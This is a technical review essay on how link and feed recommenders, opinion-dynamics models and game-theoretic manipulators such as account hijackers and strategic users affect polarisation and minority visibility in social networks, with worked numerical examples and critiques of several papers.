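Friend-of-friend recommendation also limits which like-minded people someone can connect with. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) isolates this effect with a voter model, in which people hold opinion 0 or 1 and change it by copying a random contact. The simulated networks have 100 people with an average of four contacts each, and start evenly split between the two opinions. In each step, a random person either copies a contact or moves one of their ties to somebody who shares their opinion. The new contact can be anyone in the network in the "global" version, but must be a friend of a friend in the "local" version.

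When no ties moved, the population reached consensus. With frequent global moves, it split into two camps of about equal size. Local moves broke it into many small groups and left more people with no contacts. In networks that began with many closed triangles, the most common group size was only about eight people. These are averages over 500 runs, and tests with 200 and 400 people gave similar results.

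Because there are only two possible opinions, the gap between the camps is always 1 unless one opinion dies out. Local search can't widen the gap, but it makes it more likely that both opinions survive. In the paper's results, the two opinions end up less imbalanced under local search, although its conclusion describes the imbalance as larger. People in both versions connect only with those who agree with them, so the comparison shows the effect of the search's reach, not whether recommendation causes homophily.

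### Networks that are already divided

The size of the effect a recommender can have also depends on the network it starts with. In *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021) generated networks of 400 people and about 5,500 follow ties. They independently varied modularity (the extent to which ties stay within communities) and initial homophily (the probability that a person starts with their community's opinion instead of a random one).

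The simulations used two opinion rules. Under the first, bounded confidence, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. Opinions range from 0 to 1, and a person moves a fifth of the way towards a contact's opinion if it is less than 0.2 away. The second rule concerns a question with a correct answer, such as whether a new drug works better than an old one. The new drug succeeds 50.5% of the time and the old one 50%. People who believe the new drug is better try it 15 times, and their followers update their beliefs from the results.

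The recommenders included Jaccard similarity, Personalised PageRank (also called rooted PageRank), SALSA (which Twitter used for its "Who to Follow" feature) and an idealised algorithm that matches people by opinion. Whenever a user accepted a suggestion, they dropped an old contact at random. Cinus and colleagues ran the simulation 500 times for each setting and compared the results with runs without a recommender.

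Their two measures are the correlation between people's opinions and the average opinion of those they follow, and the random-walk controversy score that Garimella and colleagues used. The table shows how much Personalised PageRank changed each measure under bounded confidence, first with random unfollowing and then when users were more likely to unfollow people with distant opinions.

| Initial homophily, modularity | Correlation: random unfollowing | Correlation: by opinion | Controversy: random unfollowing | Controversy: by opinion |
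|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | −0.03 | +0.64 | +0.13 | +0.25 |
| Low, high | −0.02 | +0.39 | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| High, low | +0.08 | +0.76 | +0.13 | +0.22 |
| High, high | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.15 |

With random unfollowing, the recommender strengthened echo chambers only if people in the same community already tended to agree and the communities were still well connected to each other. Networks that were already divided had little room to change. But the controversy score rose by 0.13 even when initial homophily was low, so the conclusion that recommenders do harm only in homophilic networks holds for just one of the measures. Recommendations based on Jaccard similarity mostly lowered the controversy score slightly, perhaps because they draw only on close contacts and so separate whole communities less.

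Opinion-based unfollowing has far larger effects, but the control runs make them hard to interpret. Without a recommender, nobody in this simulation gains or drops ties, so the increase of 0.76 combines the effects of the suggestions and the unfollowing. A fairer control would have let users unfollow by opinion and then follow random strangers, as Bhalla and colleagues did in one of their controls. Neither measure shows how far apart the groups are, because opinions can correlate perfectly across ties even when the two sides differ only slightly.

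### Which comes first, segregation or polarisation?

Networks can become equally divided in different ways. Opinions may split first, after which people drop contacts whose views have become too distant, or people may first sort themselves into like-minded circles whose opinions then move further apart. Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), in *Segregation Before Polarization*, examined how recommendation affects which happens first.

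One simulation has 500 people who each follow about 15 others and see ten recommended posts per round. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and people reject posts that are 0.45 or more from their own opinion and accept the rest. Everyone moves a fraction α of the way towards the average opinion in the posts they accept. With probability q, a person also unfollows someone whose post they rejected and follows the author of a recommended post they accepted. The platform recommends random posts, posts by people who share many contacts with the user, or posts closest to the user's opinion.

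Whether opinions polarised or the network segregated first depended strongly on how fast opinions changed compared with ties. With random recommendations and q = 0.025, polarisation came first when α was 0.05, but segregation came first when α was 0.005. Recommending posts by opinion made segregation more likely to come first when the two speeds were similar, but favoured early polarisation in some cases where opinions changed much faster than ties. With recommendations based on shared contacts, polarisation came first more often.

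Populations that segregated early almost always reached consensus eventually if users never reposted anything. With reposting, many of these populations settled into two or more separate clusters. Reposting also led to 34% more unfollowing in them, since users may reject a post reposted by a contact they otherwise agree with.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that recommending by opinion delays polarisation but ultimately makes it more intense. Their evidence for the greater intensity is mostly about the network. Among populations that segregated first, those with opinion-based recommendations had 7% more closed triangles of followers than those with recommendations based on shared contacts. This small difference measures how tightly people cluster rather than how far apart the clusters' opinions are. In populations that reached consensus, opinion-based recommendations reduced polarisation along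 the way.

### Language models as users

In all these simulations, a formula determines how people react to a post. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) replaced the formula with language models, mainly OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. Each of 100 agents has a level of stubbornness and one of 11 stances on a topic such as remote work. In each of 200 steps, one agent writes a post, and every agent who sees it chooses a new stance. The agents don't remember earlier posts.

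The network starts with about 250 ties. In one version, the platform adds 200 recommended ties before the first post, and these remain for the whole run. In another, the platform does not change the ties but shows each post to four extra people. Both versions select people either by Jaccard similarity or by a random walk that favours similar opinions. The control has no recommendations.

Polarisation here means the variance of opinions, which can't exceed 1. After 200 steps it averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Opinions also ended further from neutral with recommendations, at an average distance of 0.90 to 0.92 compared with 0.80 without. But agents with recommendations saw more posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped the runs with recommendations at the same total number of views as the runs without, polarisation was only 0.04 to 0.08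 higher. They did not compare these recommenders with one that picks people at random, so part of the remaining difference could come from contact with new people, however they are chosen.

The increase is still notable because, under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, new ties never raise conflict and usually lower polarisation. The agents' reactions help explain the increase. After reading a post from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. After reading a more moderate post from their own side, they became more extreme in 18% to 23% of cases. They were most likely to change their stance when the post's author held an opinion 0.4 to 0.6 away from theirs, and seldom changed it when the author was at the opposite extreme, much as in bounded confidence models.

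Tone mattered too. Adding a dismissive sentence to a post, without changing its stance, cut opponents' average movement towards the post's author from 0.23 to 0.06. In a numerical model, the two posts would be identical. However, some of the agents' behaviour is an artefact of the language model used. Agents running on GPT-4.1-mini drifted slightly towards the positive side of the scale whatever they read, and those running on a DeepSeek model drifted towards the negative side. The simulation shows what could happen if people reacted like these agents, but it can't establish that they do.

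### Predictions that lead to consensus

Personalisation can also bring groups together, at least in theory. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, leave the network fixed and let the platform's predictions change along with opinions. The platform predicts each user's opinion from what they last expressed and shows them matching content. This content shifts the user's starting point from s_i to

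(1 − β)s_i + βf_i,

where f_i is the prediction and β is the platform's influence. Users then influence each other by the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, the platform observes the result and updates its predictions, and the cycle repeats.

If the platform predicts perfectly and waits for opinions to settle, the final prediction equals the expressed opinion z_i. Substituting this into the equation for settled opinions gives (I + L)z = (1 − β)s + βz, or

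((1 − β)I + L)z = (1 − β)s.

The platform's influence has the same effect as reducing the weight of everyone's innate opinion from 1 to 1 − β. In the network of 200 people, the gap between the groups falls from 0.18 without the platform to 0.095 at β = 0.5 and 0.02 at β = 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove that opinions on any connected network approach consensus as β approaches 1, as long as everyone gives some weight to their contacts' opinions and some to their own innate opinion.

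This happens because the platform shows people only the opinions they express, which already reflect their contacts' influence. Each time the platform repeats those opinions, people's innate opinions carry less weight, and the model moves closer to DeGroot's.

Suppose a platform can observe the opinions of only some users and predicts the average of those opinions for everyone else. Even a person who ignores all their contacts will then respond to the opinions of people they have never met, because those opinions affect what the platform shows them. Wu and colleagues also ran simulations on networks from Yelp and the Slovak social network Pokec, using innate opinions estimated from reviews and profiles. When platform influence was at its maximum, the variance of opinions fell to nearly zero after 50 updates under all four prediction methods they tried.

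The result depends on what the personalised content displaces. In this model, it takes weight from people's innate opinions and leaves their contacts' influence intact. If it instead took half the weight of every tie, the gap in the network of 200 would grow from 0.18 to 0.33. The second assumption may be closer to the truth, since an hour spent on agreeable videos could leave a user less time for friends.

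### When recommenders widen or narrow the gap

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommenders and polarisation, finds no uniform relationship between the two. The simulations also give conflicting results, but their differences can be traced to particular assumptions.

| Conditions | Group gap | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Users drop opponents and the platform suggests friends of friends | Widens, but permanent ties limit it | Bhalla and colleagues |
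| Users drop contacts at random and the platform suggests friends of friends | Hardly changes | Bhalla and colleagues |
| Allies reinforce each other and the platform strongly favours similar people | Widens as groups move to opposite extremes | Dantas Franco and colleagues |
| Allies reinforce each other and the platform suggests people at random | Closes, with everyone near one extreme | Dantas Franco and colleagues |
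| The platform repeats users' own opinions to them and contacts keep their influence | Narrows towards zero | Wu and colleagues |

The gap between the groups can depend as much on which contacts people drop as on whom the platform suggests. In the same network of 200, a recommender that picks strangers in proportion to shared contacts makes about 40% of new ties cross between the groups. If everyone replaces four of their 20 ties and drops contacts at random, each person loses one cross-group tie on average and gains 1.6, and the gap narrows from 0.18 to 0.16. If 60% of the contacts they drop are from the other group, they lose 2.4 cross-group ties on average and still gain 1.6, and the gap widens from 0.18 to 0.21.

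## How link recommendation changes which group is seen

A recommender can favour one group without widening the gap between the two. If it mostly suggests members of the majority, everyone, including the minority, hears from the majority more often. The gap may then stay the same while opinions move closer to the majority's.

Researchers measure this advantage in more than one way. Exposure is the share of all recommendations that name a member of a given group. *Link recommendations* (Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) defines visibility as the minority's share of the top 10% of users ranked by PageRank. PageRank uses the same random walk as rooted PageRank, except that the jumps lead to a random user instead of back to the starting user. A user's score is the share of time the walk spends on them, so prominent followers raise it more. A minority that makes up 30% of users has neutral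 visibility if it holds 30% of the top places.

### From being seen to being influential

Suppose 70 people start with an opinion of 1 and 30 with −1. Everyone follows 20 accounts and, under DeGroot's rule, adopts the average opinion of those accounts. Majority members follow 17 of their own group and 3 of the minority, while minority members follow 13 of their own and 7 of the majority. Everyone then accepts a recommendation to replace one minority account they follow with a majority account.

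| Round | Original follows: majority, minority | After the recommendation: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, −1.00 | 1.00, −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.70, −0.30 | 0.80, −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.55, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.20 |
| In the end | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.60, 0.60 |

The recommendation moves the consensus from 0.40 to 0.60, but a study of the gap alone would find no effect, because the gap halves every round in both cases. If the majority gives a share *a* of its attention to the minority, and the minority gives a share *b* to the majority, then *b* times the majority's opinion plus *a* times the minority's stays the same from round to round. The majority's starting opinion therefore has a weight of *b*/(*a* + *b*) in the consensus. The recommendation raises this weight from 70% (0.35/0.50) to 80% (0.40/0.50).

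The majority's share of all follows rises less, from 70% to 75%. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that people are influential in DeGroot's model when influential people listen to them. Most of the majority's new followers belong to the majority.

Friedkin and Johnsen (2014) point out in *Two Steps to Obfuscation* that PageRank is identical to a measure of average influence from their 1990 model of opinion change. With Google's usual setting, the two match if everyone puts 15% weight on their initial opinion and 85% on the people they follow. A group's total PageRank is then the weight of its initial opinions in the average expressed opinion. In the example, the majority's PageRank rises from 70% to 77% and the average opinion moves from 0.40 to 0.55, while the gap stays at 0.52. Proskurnikov and Tempo add that PageRank scores approach the DeGroot weights as the weight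 on initial opinions shrinks to zero.

Under the modern Friedkin-Johnsen rule with mutual ties, the average opinion never changes, so none of this can happen. Visibility affects the average only if ties run one way, like follows on X, or if people divide a fixed amount of attention among their contacts.

For this reason, I doubt one claim by Papachristou and Kleinberg. Their measure, consensus disparity, compares the opinions that would result from one group's innate opinions alone with those that would result from the other's. On a network of political blogs with mutual ties, it reaches its maximum of 1 while polarisation is only 0.1, and they conclude that one ideological group dominates. But they give the two sides equal and opposite innate opinions, which makes the measure equal 1 on any network with mutual ties. Subtracting one group's contribution from the other's is equivalent to giving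 everyone the same innate opinion, which averaging leaves unchanged.

Few studies measure visibility and opinion change together. *Modeling Public Opinion Dynamics* (2025) comes close. It combines a "spiral of silence", in which people may keep their opinions to themselves, with a network that grows through homophily and friend-of-friend ties, but those ties represent people's own habits rather than a platform's suggestions. The recommender simulations below measure only who gets seen, so any effect on opinions is inferred. Even inferring influence from visibility is approximate, because a group can lose places in the top 10% without losing much of its total PageRank.

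### Which group gains

Ferrara and colleagues generated networks of 1,000 users who followed about 30 accounts each on average. Users preferred popular accounts and, to an adjustable degree, accounts from their own group. The own-group preference ranged from 0 to 1 for each group, with 0.5 as neutral. In each of 30 rounds, every user followed one recommended account and unfollowed an old one at random.

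They compared five recommenders, none of which used group membership. The first three were Personalised PageRank, a version of Twitter's "Who to Follow", and a count of two-step paths to friends of friends. The fourth suggested people who follow the same accounts as the user. The fifth, Node2Vec, turns each user's position in the network into a list of numbers and suggests the person with the most similar list.

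The first three behaved alike, usually leaving the visibility of a 30% minority about the same. The larger changes they caused were mostly decreases, especially when both groups preferred to follow each other. Recommending people who follow the same accounts caused large increases and large decreases, and Node2Vec caused small changes.

A rough calculation reproduces the direction of change in three of their cases. It assumes that all accounts are equally popular and that the recommender takes two random steps along the ties.

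| Preference for own group: minority, majority | Existing follows that go to the minority | Recommended follows that go to the minority | Minority's visibility in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8 | 26% | 23% | Fell |
| 0.9, 0.7 | 35% | 38% | Rose |
| 0.2, 0.2 | 47% | 38% | Fell |

In the first row, the groups have equal preferences, but the minority has fewer members to follow, so only 63% of its follows go to its own members, compared with 90% for the majority. A second step along the ties adds to the imbalance. In the last row, people mostly follow the other group, so two steps often lead back to their own. The minority gains followers among its own members but loses more among the majority. This would explain why ties within the minority could increase while its visibility fell, a result that surprised Ferrara and colleagues.

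The effect of minority size also depended on homophily. When the majority preferred to follow the minority, small minorities generally lost more visibility than large ones. When both groups preferred to follow their own members, the first three recommenders hurt larger minorities more. When only the majority had this preference, size hardly mattered for most recommenders.

*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2021) started with data on 500,000 users of Tuenti, a Spanish social network. Two users had a tie if one had posted on the other's wall, and the two groups were split at age 16. The researchers then relabelled users and moved ties to create minorities of 10% to 45% with different levels of homophily. In each of 20 rounds, a fifth of users received three suggestions and accepted one on average, and no user dropped a tie.

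A minority that favoured itself got more than its share of recommendations, and one that favoured the majority got less. The effect was strong for SALSA, the method behind "Who to Follow", and for collaborative filtering, which learns from patterns in whom users follow. It was weak for Adamic/Adar and for random friends of friends. With collaborative filtering, the minority's advantage grew quickly and then levelled off, while with SALSA it was still growing after 20 rounds. It made little difference which of the three suggestions users accepted.

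Fabbri and colleagues conclude that a minority's homophily determines how fast the disparity grows and that the minority's size determines how large the disparity gets. But they reverse these roles when they describe the simulations behind this conclusion, so I would trust only the weaker claim that both homophily and size matter.

The two papers seem to disagree about networks where both groups favour their own members. The minority gained exposure in the Tuenti version but lost visibility in the first row of the table, probably because the papers define homophily differently.

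Ferrara and colleagues define it as a preference, and when both groups have the same preference, the smaller one has fewer ties within itself. Fabbri and colleagues define it by the resulting ties, and in their network both groups keep about 90% of their ties inside the group. If everyone has the same number of ties, a 30% minority then receives 34% of all ties, compared with 26% in the first row of the table. The minority therefore starts with an advantage in Fabbri and colleagues' network but a disadvantage under Ferrara and colleagues' definition.

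*Stronger together?* (2024) describes a "homophily trap", in which minorities that make up less than 25% of a network become less visible by favouring their own group. The 10% minority in the Tuenti simulations avoided this trap, perhaps because the majority was neutral and kept following minority members.

### A few accounts take most of the gain

When a group gains exposure, most of its members may receive little of it. In the Tuenti network with a 10% minority that favoured itself, the best-connected 1% of the minority received more than 75% of the group's exposure after five rounds. Where the minority favoured the majority, only the top 3% of majority members still appeared in recommendations after 15 rounds. Adamic/Adar concentrated exposure less, but a fifth of users still received 75% of it.

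Four of the five recommenders that Ferrara and colleagues tested also made follower counts more unequal, while the fifth, Node2Vec, made them more equal. Data from Twitter's recommender suggest a similar advantage for popular accounts. A minority that becomes more visible may therefore mainly spread the views of its most popular members, which may not be typical of the group.

Feed ranking can add to the advantage of well-connected users. In *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 users who all behaved alike and reacted to posts at random. When the feed ranked all posts by popularity, 71% of creators never appeared in anyone's feed, and the most visible creators were not especially well connected. When the feed put followed accounts first and ranked their posts by popularity, nearly every creator appeared in someone's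 feed. But the share of users reached by the best-connected 5% was up to about 40 percentage points higher than when the feed put followed accounts first and showed their posts in chronological order. The simulation had no opinion groups, but a group with more well-connected members would presumably benefit.

### Effects that appear later

After a recommender is switched off, its effect can change sign. In *Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) simulated a growing network in which newcomers first meet strangers and then friends of their new contacts. For a limited period, all users also received recommendations. The researchers compared each run with one that had no recommendations.

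Friend-of-friend recommendations at first made the number of contacts more equal across users. After the recommendations stopped, inequality rose well above its level in the runs without them. Users who had been present during the recommendations kept their extra contacts, while later arrivals got none, and the well-connected early users became a shrinking share of the population. A group that joined a platform late could therefore be at a lasting disadvantage. The later rise in inequality was smaller when users dropped an old tie for each new one.

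Recommended ties also lead to other ties. If a platform connects Ana and Ben, a newcomer who befriends Ben may meet Ana through him. In the simulations, such ties kept forming after the recommendations ended, which slowed the network's return to its natural course.

These effects make simple evaluations unreliable. Comparing the network before and after friend-of-friend recommendations gave an estimate of their effect on clustering that was roughly twice the true effect, because clustering was already changing. For a recommender that matched similar people, the same comparison gave an estimate with the wrong sign. Giving recommendations to a random subset of users did not fully remove the error, because their new ties also changed the network around everyone else. Even after a correction for this, such tests underestimated the effect of friend-of-friend recommendations on homophily and overestimated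 the effect of matching similar people.

Both studies of minorities, by Ferrara and colleagues and by Fabbri and colleagues, compare later rounds with the start of the simulation. Nobody in their networks joins or makes friends without the recommender. Their results therefore don't show how visible the minority would have become if the platform had made no suggestions.

### Giving both groups a fair share

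One remedy is to recommend each group in proportion to its size. Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues (2022), some of them LinkedIn researchers, tested this on 1,000 simulated members in *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems*. The majority group made up 65% of members and started with about 30% more connections per person than the minority. Without intervention, the majority received 75.5% of the exposure, and its lead in connections grew to about 60%.

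Under the proportional rule, the majority's exposure fell to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. Its lead in connections still grew, but more slowly, and minority members had an average of only two more connections than without the rule. Majority members had larger networks, so they asked for recommendations more often and connected with more of the people they saw. A rule that equalised the groups' expected chances of gaining a connection from each list did slightly better, but the lead kept growing for the same reason.

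In *Inducing Efficient and Equitable Professional Networks Through Link Recommendations*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2026) favour recommending cross-group ties. In their model, people pass spare job opportunities to their contacts. Without recommendations, inequality can grow even if nobody prefers their own group, because privileged people gain little from connecting with people who have few opportunities to share. If the groups start out unequal enough, cross-group recommendations reduce both inequality and the number of wasted opportunities. The efficiency argument does not apply to opinions, because passing on an opinion does not use it up.

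A platform could also try to make PageRank itself fairer. *Efficient Edge Rewiring Strategies for Enhancing PageRank Fairness* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as unfair to a group if the group's total PageRank is below its share of the population. Its algorithm looks for the most effective follows to redirect. It usually picks a central user and replaces an account they follow that is far from the disadvantaged group with one close to it. In a small example, redirecting a single tie raises the group's PageRank from 0.13 to 0.17. *Fairness-aware PageRank via Edge Reweighting* (Wang, 2025) changes only the weights of ties, and also finds that very small changes can make PageRank much fairer.

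Neither paper models opinions, but the link between PageRank and influence suggests how such changes could affect them. In the example of 100 people, under the 1990 rule, raising the minority's PageRank from 23% back to 30% would move the average opinion from 0.55 back to 0.40, but the gap between the groups could stay the same.

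## Games with manipulators, attention-seeking users and platforms

Some actors try to change how opinions form. A foreign government may want another country's citizens to quarrel, and a platform may want its users to stay longer. Their success depends on how everyone else reacts, so researchers often model them with game theory. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule describes a game even when nobody is trying to manipulate anyone.

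### Averaging as a game

Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give each person the cost

(z_i − s_i)² + Σ_j w_ij(z_i − z_j)².

The first term is the discomfort of voicing an opinion other than one's innate one, and the second is the discomfort of differing from one's contacts. If the contacts' opinions are fixed, the z_i that minimizes the sum of the two terms is exactly the Friedkin-Johnsen average. The settled opinions are therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can reduce their total discomfort by changing only their own opinion.

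The equilibrium does not minimise the total cost, because people ignore how moving closer to their contacts would lower their contacts' costs. Suppose three people in a row have innate opinions of 0, 1/2 and 1, with ties of weight 1. They settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, at a total cost of 3/8. If the outer two moved further towards the middle, to 1/3 and 2/3, the total would fall to 1/3. The ratio of the two costs is 9/8, and Bindel and colleagues prove that no network with mutual ties has a higher ratio.

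The proof splits opinions into patterns that social influence shrinks without changing their shape. Each pattern v satisfies Lv = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue, and influence reduces it to 1/(1 + λ) of its original size. A split between two groups with few cross-group ties has a low λ, so much of it remains. A pattern in which people disagree with their own contacts has a high λ and nearly disappears. The cost ratio reaches 9/8 only for patterns with λ = 1, which influence cuts in half.

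The total cost at equilibrium can be close to the minimum even when the gap between groups is much larger than it would be at that minimum. The opinions that minimize total cost are the ones people would reach if every tie had twice its weight. In the network of 200 people with five cross-group ties each, doubling the weights would reduce the gap from 0.182 to 0.095, although the total cost at equilibrium is only 4% above the minimum.

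With one-way ties, the ratio has no upper limit. For example, a celebrity with an innate opinion of 1 might listen to nobody, while 100 followers with innate opinions of 0 listen only to the celebrity. Each follower then voices 1/2, and the total cost is 50. If the celebrity said 0 instead, the total would be 1. If the celebrity starts listening to even one follower, the celebrity moves to 2/3, all the followers move to 1/3, and the total cost falls to about 22.

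### Creators and users who want attention

The celebrity example can also describe content creators, who may adapt to their audience to keep it. Suppose two creators have innate opinions of 1 and −1, their fans have innate opinions of 0.2 and −0.2, and each fan listens only to their own creator. If the creators ignore their fans, the fans express opinions of 0.6 and −0.6, a gap of 1.2. If each creator gives their fans' average expressed opinion as much weight as their own innate opinion, the gap narrows to 0.93.

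With the opinions swapped, the creators are at 0.2 and −0.2 and their fans at 1 and −1. The gap is again 1.2 if the creators ignore their fans, but it widens to 1.47 if they adapt. Creators who follow their audience therefore narrow the gap when their fans are milder than the creators and widen it when their fans are more extreme.

The game can include users who want likes by adding this desire to their cost functions. If a like rewards agreement with a contact, it works as extra weight on that tie. The two-group formula then implies that likes from a user's own side leave the gap unchanged, while likes from the other side narrow it.

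Attention-seeking affects the gap between groups differently when likes reward outspokenness. Suppose users gain 2r for every unit they move towards their own side's extreme. When they minimise the new cost, their opinions are the same as if everyone's innate opinion were r closer to that extreme. In the network of 200, r = 0.5 would raise the gap from 0.18 to 0.27.

### Sowing discord on a budget

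Russia's Internet Research Agency, which US prosecutors accused of trying "to sow discord" in American politics, prompted much of the research on outside manipulators. Such an actor may not care which side wins. *Adversarial Perturbations of Opinion Dynamics in Networks* (Gaitonde, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2020) starts with a population that is neutral on some issue. An adversary plants innate opinions, for instance through fake news, subject to a budget Σs_i² ≤ R², and people then influence one another as usual.

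The highest conflict the adversary can cause is

R²/(1 + λ₁),

where λ₁ is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. The best attack uses the corresponding pattern, which roughly means planting opposite opinions on the two sides of the network's weakest division. Networks with two large parts and few ties between them are therefore the most vulnerable.

Suppose an adversary plants the opinion 1 in one group of 100 people and −1 in another, and everyone has 20 ties. If half of each person's ties cross between the groups, conflict reaches about 10 and the gap between the groups 0.10. If only one tie in 20 crosses, the same planted opinions produce a conflict of 67 and a gap of 0.67. For a given total tie weight, the most robust network spreads the weight evenly over all pairs of people. Sparse networks without a bottleneck, called expanders, are also robust.

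An adversary who wants disagreement faces a dilemma, because the ties that make a difference of opinion count as disagreement also shrink it. A pattern with eigenvalue λ produces disagreement of

R²λ/(1 + λ)²,

which peaks at R²/4 when λ = 1. The best attack therefore depends on how strongly people influence each other. If Ben has ties of weight 1 with Ana and Cal, the adversary should plant opposite opinions in Ana and Cal and leave Ben neutral. If the ties have a weight of only 1/3, the adversary should set Ben against both of them. Gaitonde and colleagues prove that as influence grows from weak to strong, every pattern in a network becomes the best one at some point.

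If the opinions people express in one election become their innate opinions for the next, the weakest division is again the best target over a long series of elections. Patterns with a higher λ fade within a few rounds, but a split along the weakest division lasts and keeps causing disagreement.

These limits assume that people argue with the same contacts who shape their opinions. If they form opinions online but argue with neighbours and colleagues, the adversary can do far more damage. In the example with one cross-group tie in 20, disagreement online is 44 and cannot exceed 50 for that budget. If each person also has 20 offline contacts who do not influence their opinions, half of them from the other group, disagreement offline is 444. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the adversary gains power whenever the two networks are divided along very different lines, although in a few special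 cases a second network weakens the attack.

### Taking over accounts

In *Network disruption*, Chen and Rácz (2020) use a different budget, in which an adversary takes over k accounts and can give each any innate opinion between 0 and 1. The other users already have their own opinions. Chen and Rácz prove that the adversary should always choose 0 or 1, because polarisation and disagreement are convex functions of each innate opinion and so are highest at an end of the scale.

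They also prove that k accounts can raise polarisation by at most 3k, and disagreement by at most 8k times the largest total tie weight of any user. Since each innate opinion has a total weight of 1 across the population, changing k of them can move expressed opinions by at most k in total.

The polarisation bound is loose. For the Twitter network that Chitra and Musco used, it allows 20 hijacked accounts to raise polarisation by up to 60. In the experiment, an algorithm that picked the most damaging account at each step raised polarisation from 0.29 to 2.34 with 20 accounts, 3.6% of the network. That is an eightfold rise, but the typical distance from the average opinion was still under 7% of the scale. The polarisation total also includes the hijacked accounts, so part of the rise may not reflect any change in other users.

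Simply hijacking the most moderate users often did nearly as much damage. Popular users were usually poorer targets, at least at first, because a hijacked account in this model still responds to its contacts' opinions to avoid suspicion, and a user's innate opinion counts for little when they have many contacts. A hijacker who made a popular account repeat one message regardless of its contacts' opinions would have more influence.

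Attacks that give random extreme opinions to randomly chosen people can lower polarisation, as they did when Chen and Rácz simulated 1,000 people in two communities with opposite leanings. Social influence mostly averages away the noise these attacks add, while the two communities' innate opinions become more alike. If the adversary hijacks half of each community, the expected gap between the communities halves. The adversary has to know which extreme to give each account in order to widen the gap.

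*Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (2023) finds that attackers who know how users are connected, but not anyone's opinions, can still cause considerable discord. It suggests that policymakers could use such results to decide what data platforms may share about users' connections.

### Users who misreport their opinions

Jalan and Papachristou (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics with Multiple Adversaries*, replace the single outsider with any number of strategic users, whose aims may conflict. Each user has the cost

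α(z_i − s_i)² + (1 − α)Σ_j w_ij(z_i − z_j)².

Jalan and Papachristou call α "susceptibility", but a higher α means more weight on one's own opinion. With α = 0.5, people follow the usual Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

A strategic user picks a false innate opinion and then acts as if it were true. The aim is to reach an outcome in which the user's own expressed opinion is close to their true innate one and their contacts agree with them. Let B_ji be the amount by which person j's expressed opinion moves when person i's reported innate opinion rises by 1. The equilibrium is the solution of a linear system with one equation for each strategic user, which can be rearranged as

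α(z_i − s_i) + (1 − α)Σ_j w_ij(1 − B_ji/B_ii)(z_i − z_j) = 0.

The equation for an honest user is the same but without the term B_ji/B_ii. Strategic users thus behave as if their ties were weaker than they are. They know that their contacts' opinions will move part of the way towards theirs, so they concede less.

For example, suppose two people have innate opinions of 1 and −1 and a tie of weight 1. If both are honest, they voice 1/3 and −1/3. If both are strategic, they pretend to hold 1.5 and −1.5 and voice 1/2 and −1/2, so the gap grows from 0.67 to 1. Each lowers their own cost by exaggerating, whether or not the other does, but when both exaggerate, their total cost is 41% higher than if both had been honest.

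People with many contacts have less to gain from exaggerating, because each contact also listens to many others. In the network of 200, a rough calculation suggests that if everyone were strategic, they would exaggerate by about 13% and the gap would grow from 0.18 to 0.21.

Jalan and Papachristou report much larger effects in experiments on the small Twitter and Reddit networks and on political blogs. They conclude that when only the best-connected 1% of users are strategic, the outcome can change "by several orders of magnitude". The size of this effect is doubtful because, in the equation above, every expressed opinion remains a weighted average of true innate opinions, so lying cannot push anyone beyond the most extreme innate opinion. In the main blog network, with opinions on a scale from 0 to 1, polarisation is 36.6 when users are honest and would be 306 under total division, so it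 could rise about eightfold at most. On Twitter, a roughly twelvefold rise would already restore the full spread of innate opinions.

They also find that adding strategic users sometimes lowers disagreement, because their efforts offset one another. A single strategic user can also lower it. Suppose Ana is neutral, Ben is at −1 and Cal is at 1, and Ben has a tie of weight 1 to each of the others. If Ana is strategic, she stays closer to neutral and draws Ben slightly towards Cal, which reduces disagreement, but only from 0.406 to 0.403.

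The price of misreporting is the total cost when users are strategic divided by the total cost when all are honest. If everyone is strategic and has the same α, Jalan and Papachristou give the upper bound

(λ_max + 4a)(λ_max + a)²/a⁵, where a = α/(1 − α)

and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Laplacian. With α = 0.5 and λ_max = 10, the bound is 1,694. For the two people above it is 54, while the actual price is 1.41. In the network of 200, the price is about 1.02 by the same rough calculation and the bound is above 10,000. So the bound shows that the harm is finite but says little about its size.

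### Finding the liars

In Jalan and Papachristou's method for detecting misreporting, the platform uses the model to calculate the innate opinions that would produce the opinions users express. It then uses a statistical test to compare the average of these innate opinions with a historical average. The platform must know every tie weight and every α, and be able to measure opinions from posts.

In simulations with the Twitter and Reddit data, the test made no errors at the 5% significance level. False alarms were impossible, however, because the simulations set the historical average equal to the true average of the same users. The test also uses only the average, so it misses lies that cancel out. The two people who claim 1.5 and −1.5 have the same average as before, and users on opposite sides of a real issue might exaggerate in this way.

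A second method tries to identify the strategic users. It assumes that users' true innate opinions are a linear function of known features, such as their community or position in the network. The platform estimates this function from the reconstructed opinions using robust regression, which limits the influence of outliers, and flags the users whose opinions deviate from it most. The platform must know in advance how many strategic users there are, and they must be few. With two communities and no other features, the method is guaranteed to find them all only if they number less than 1/17 of the larger community.

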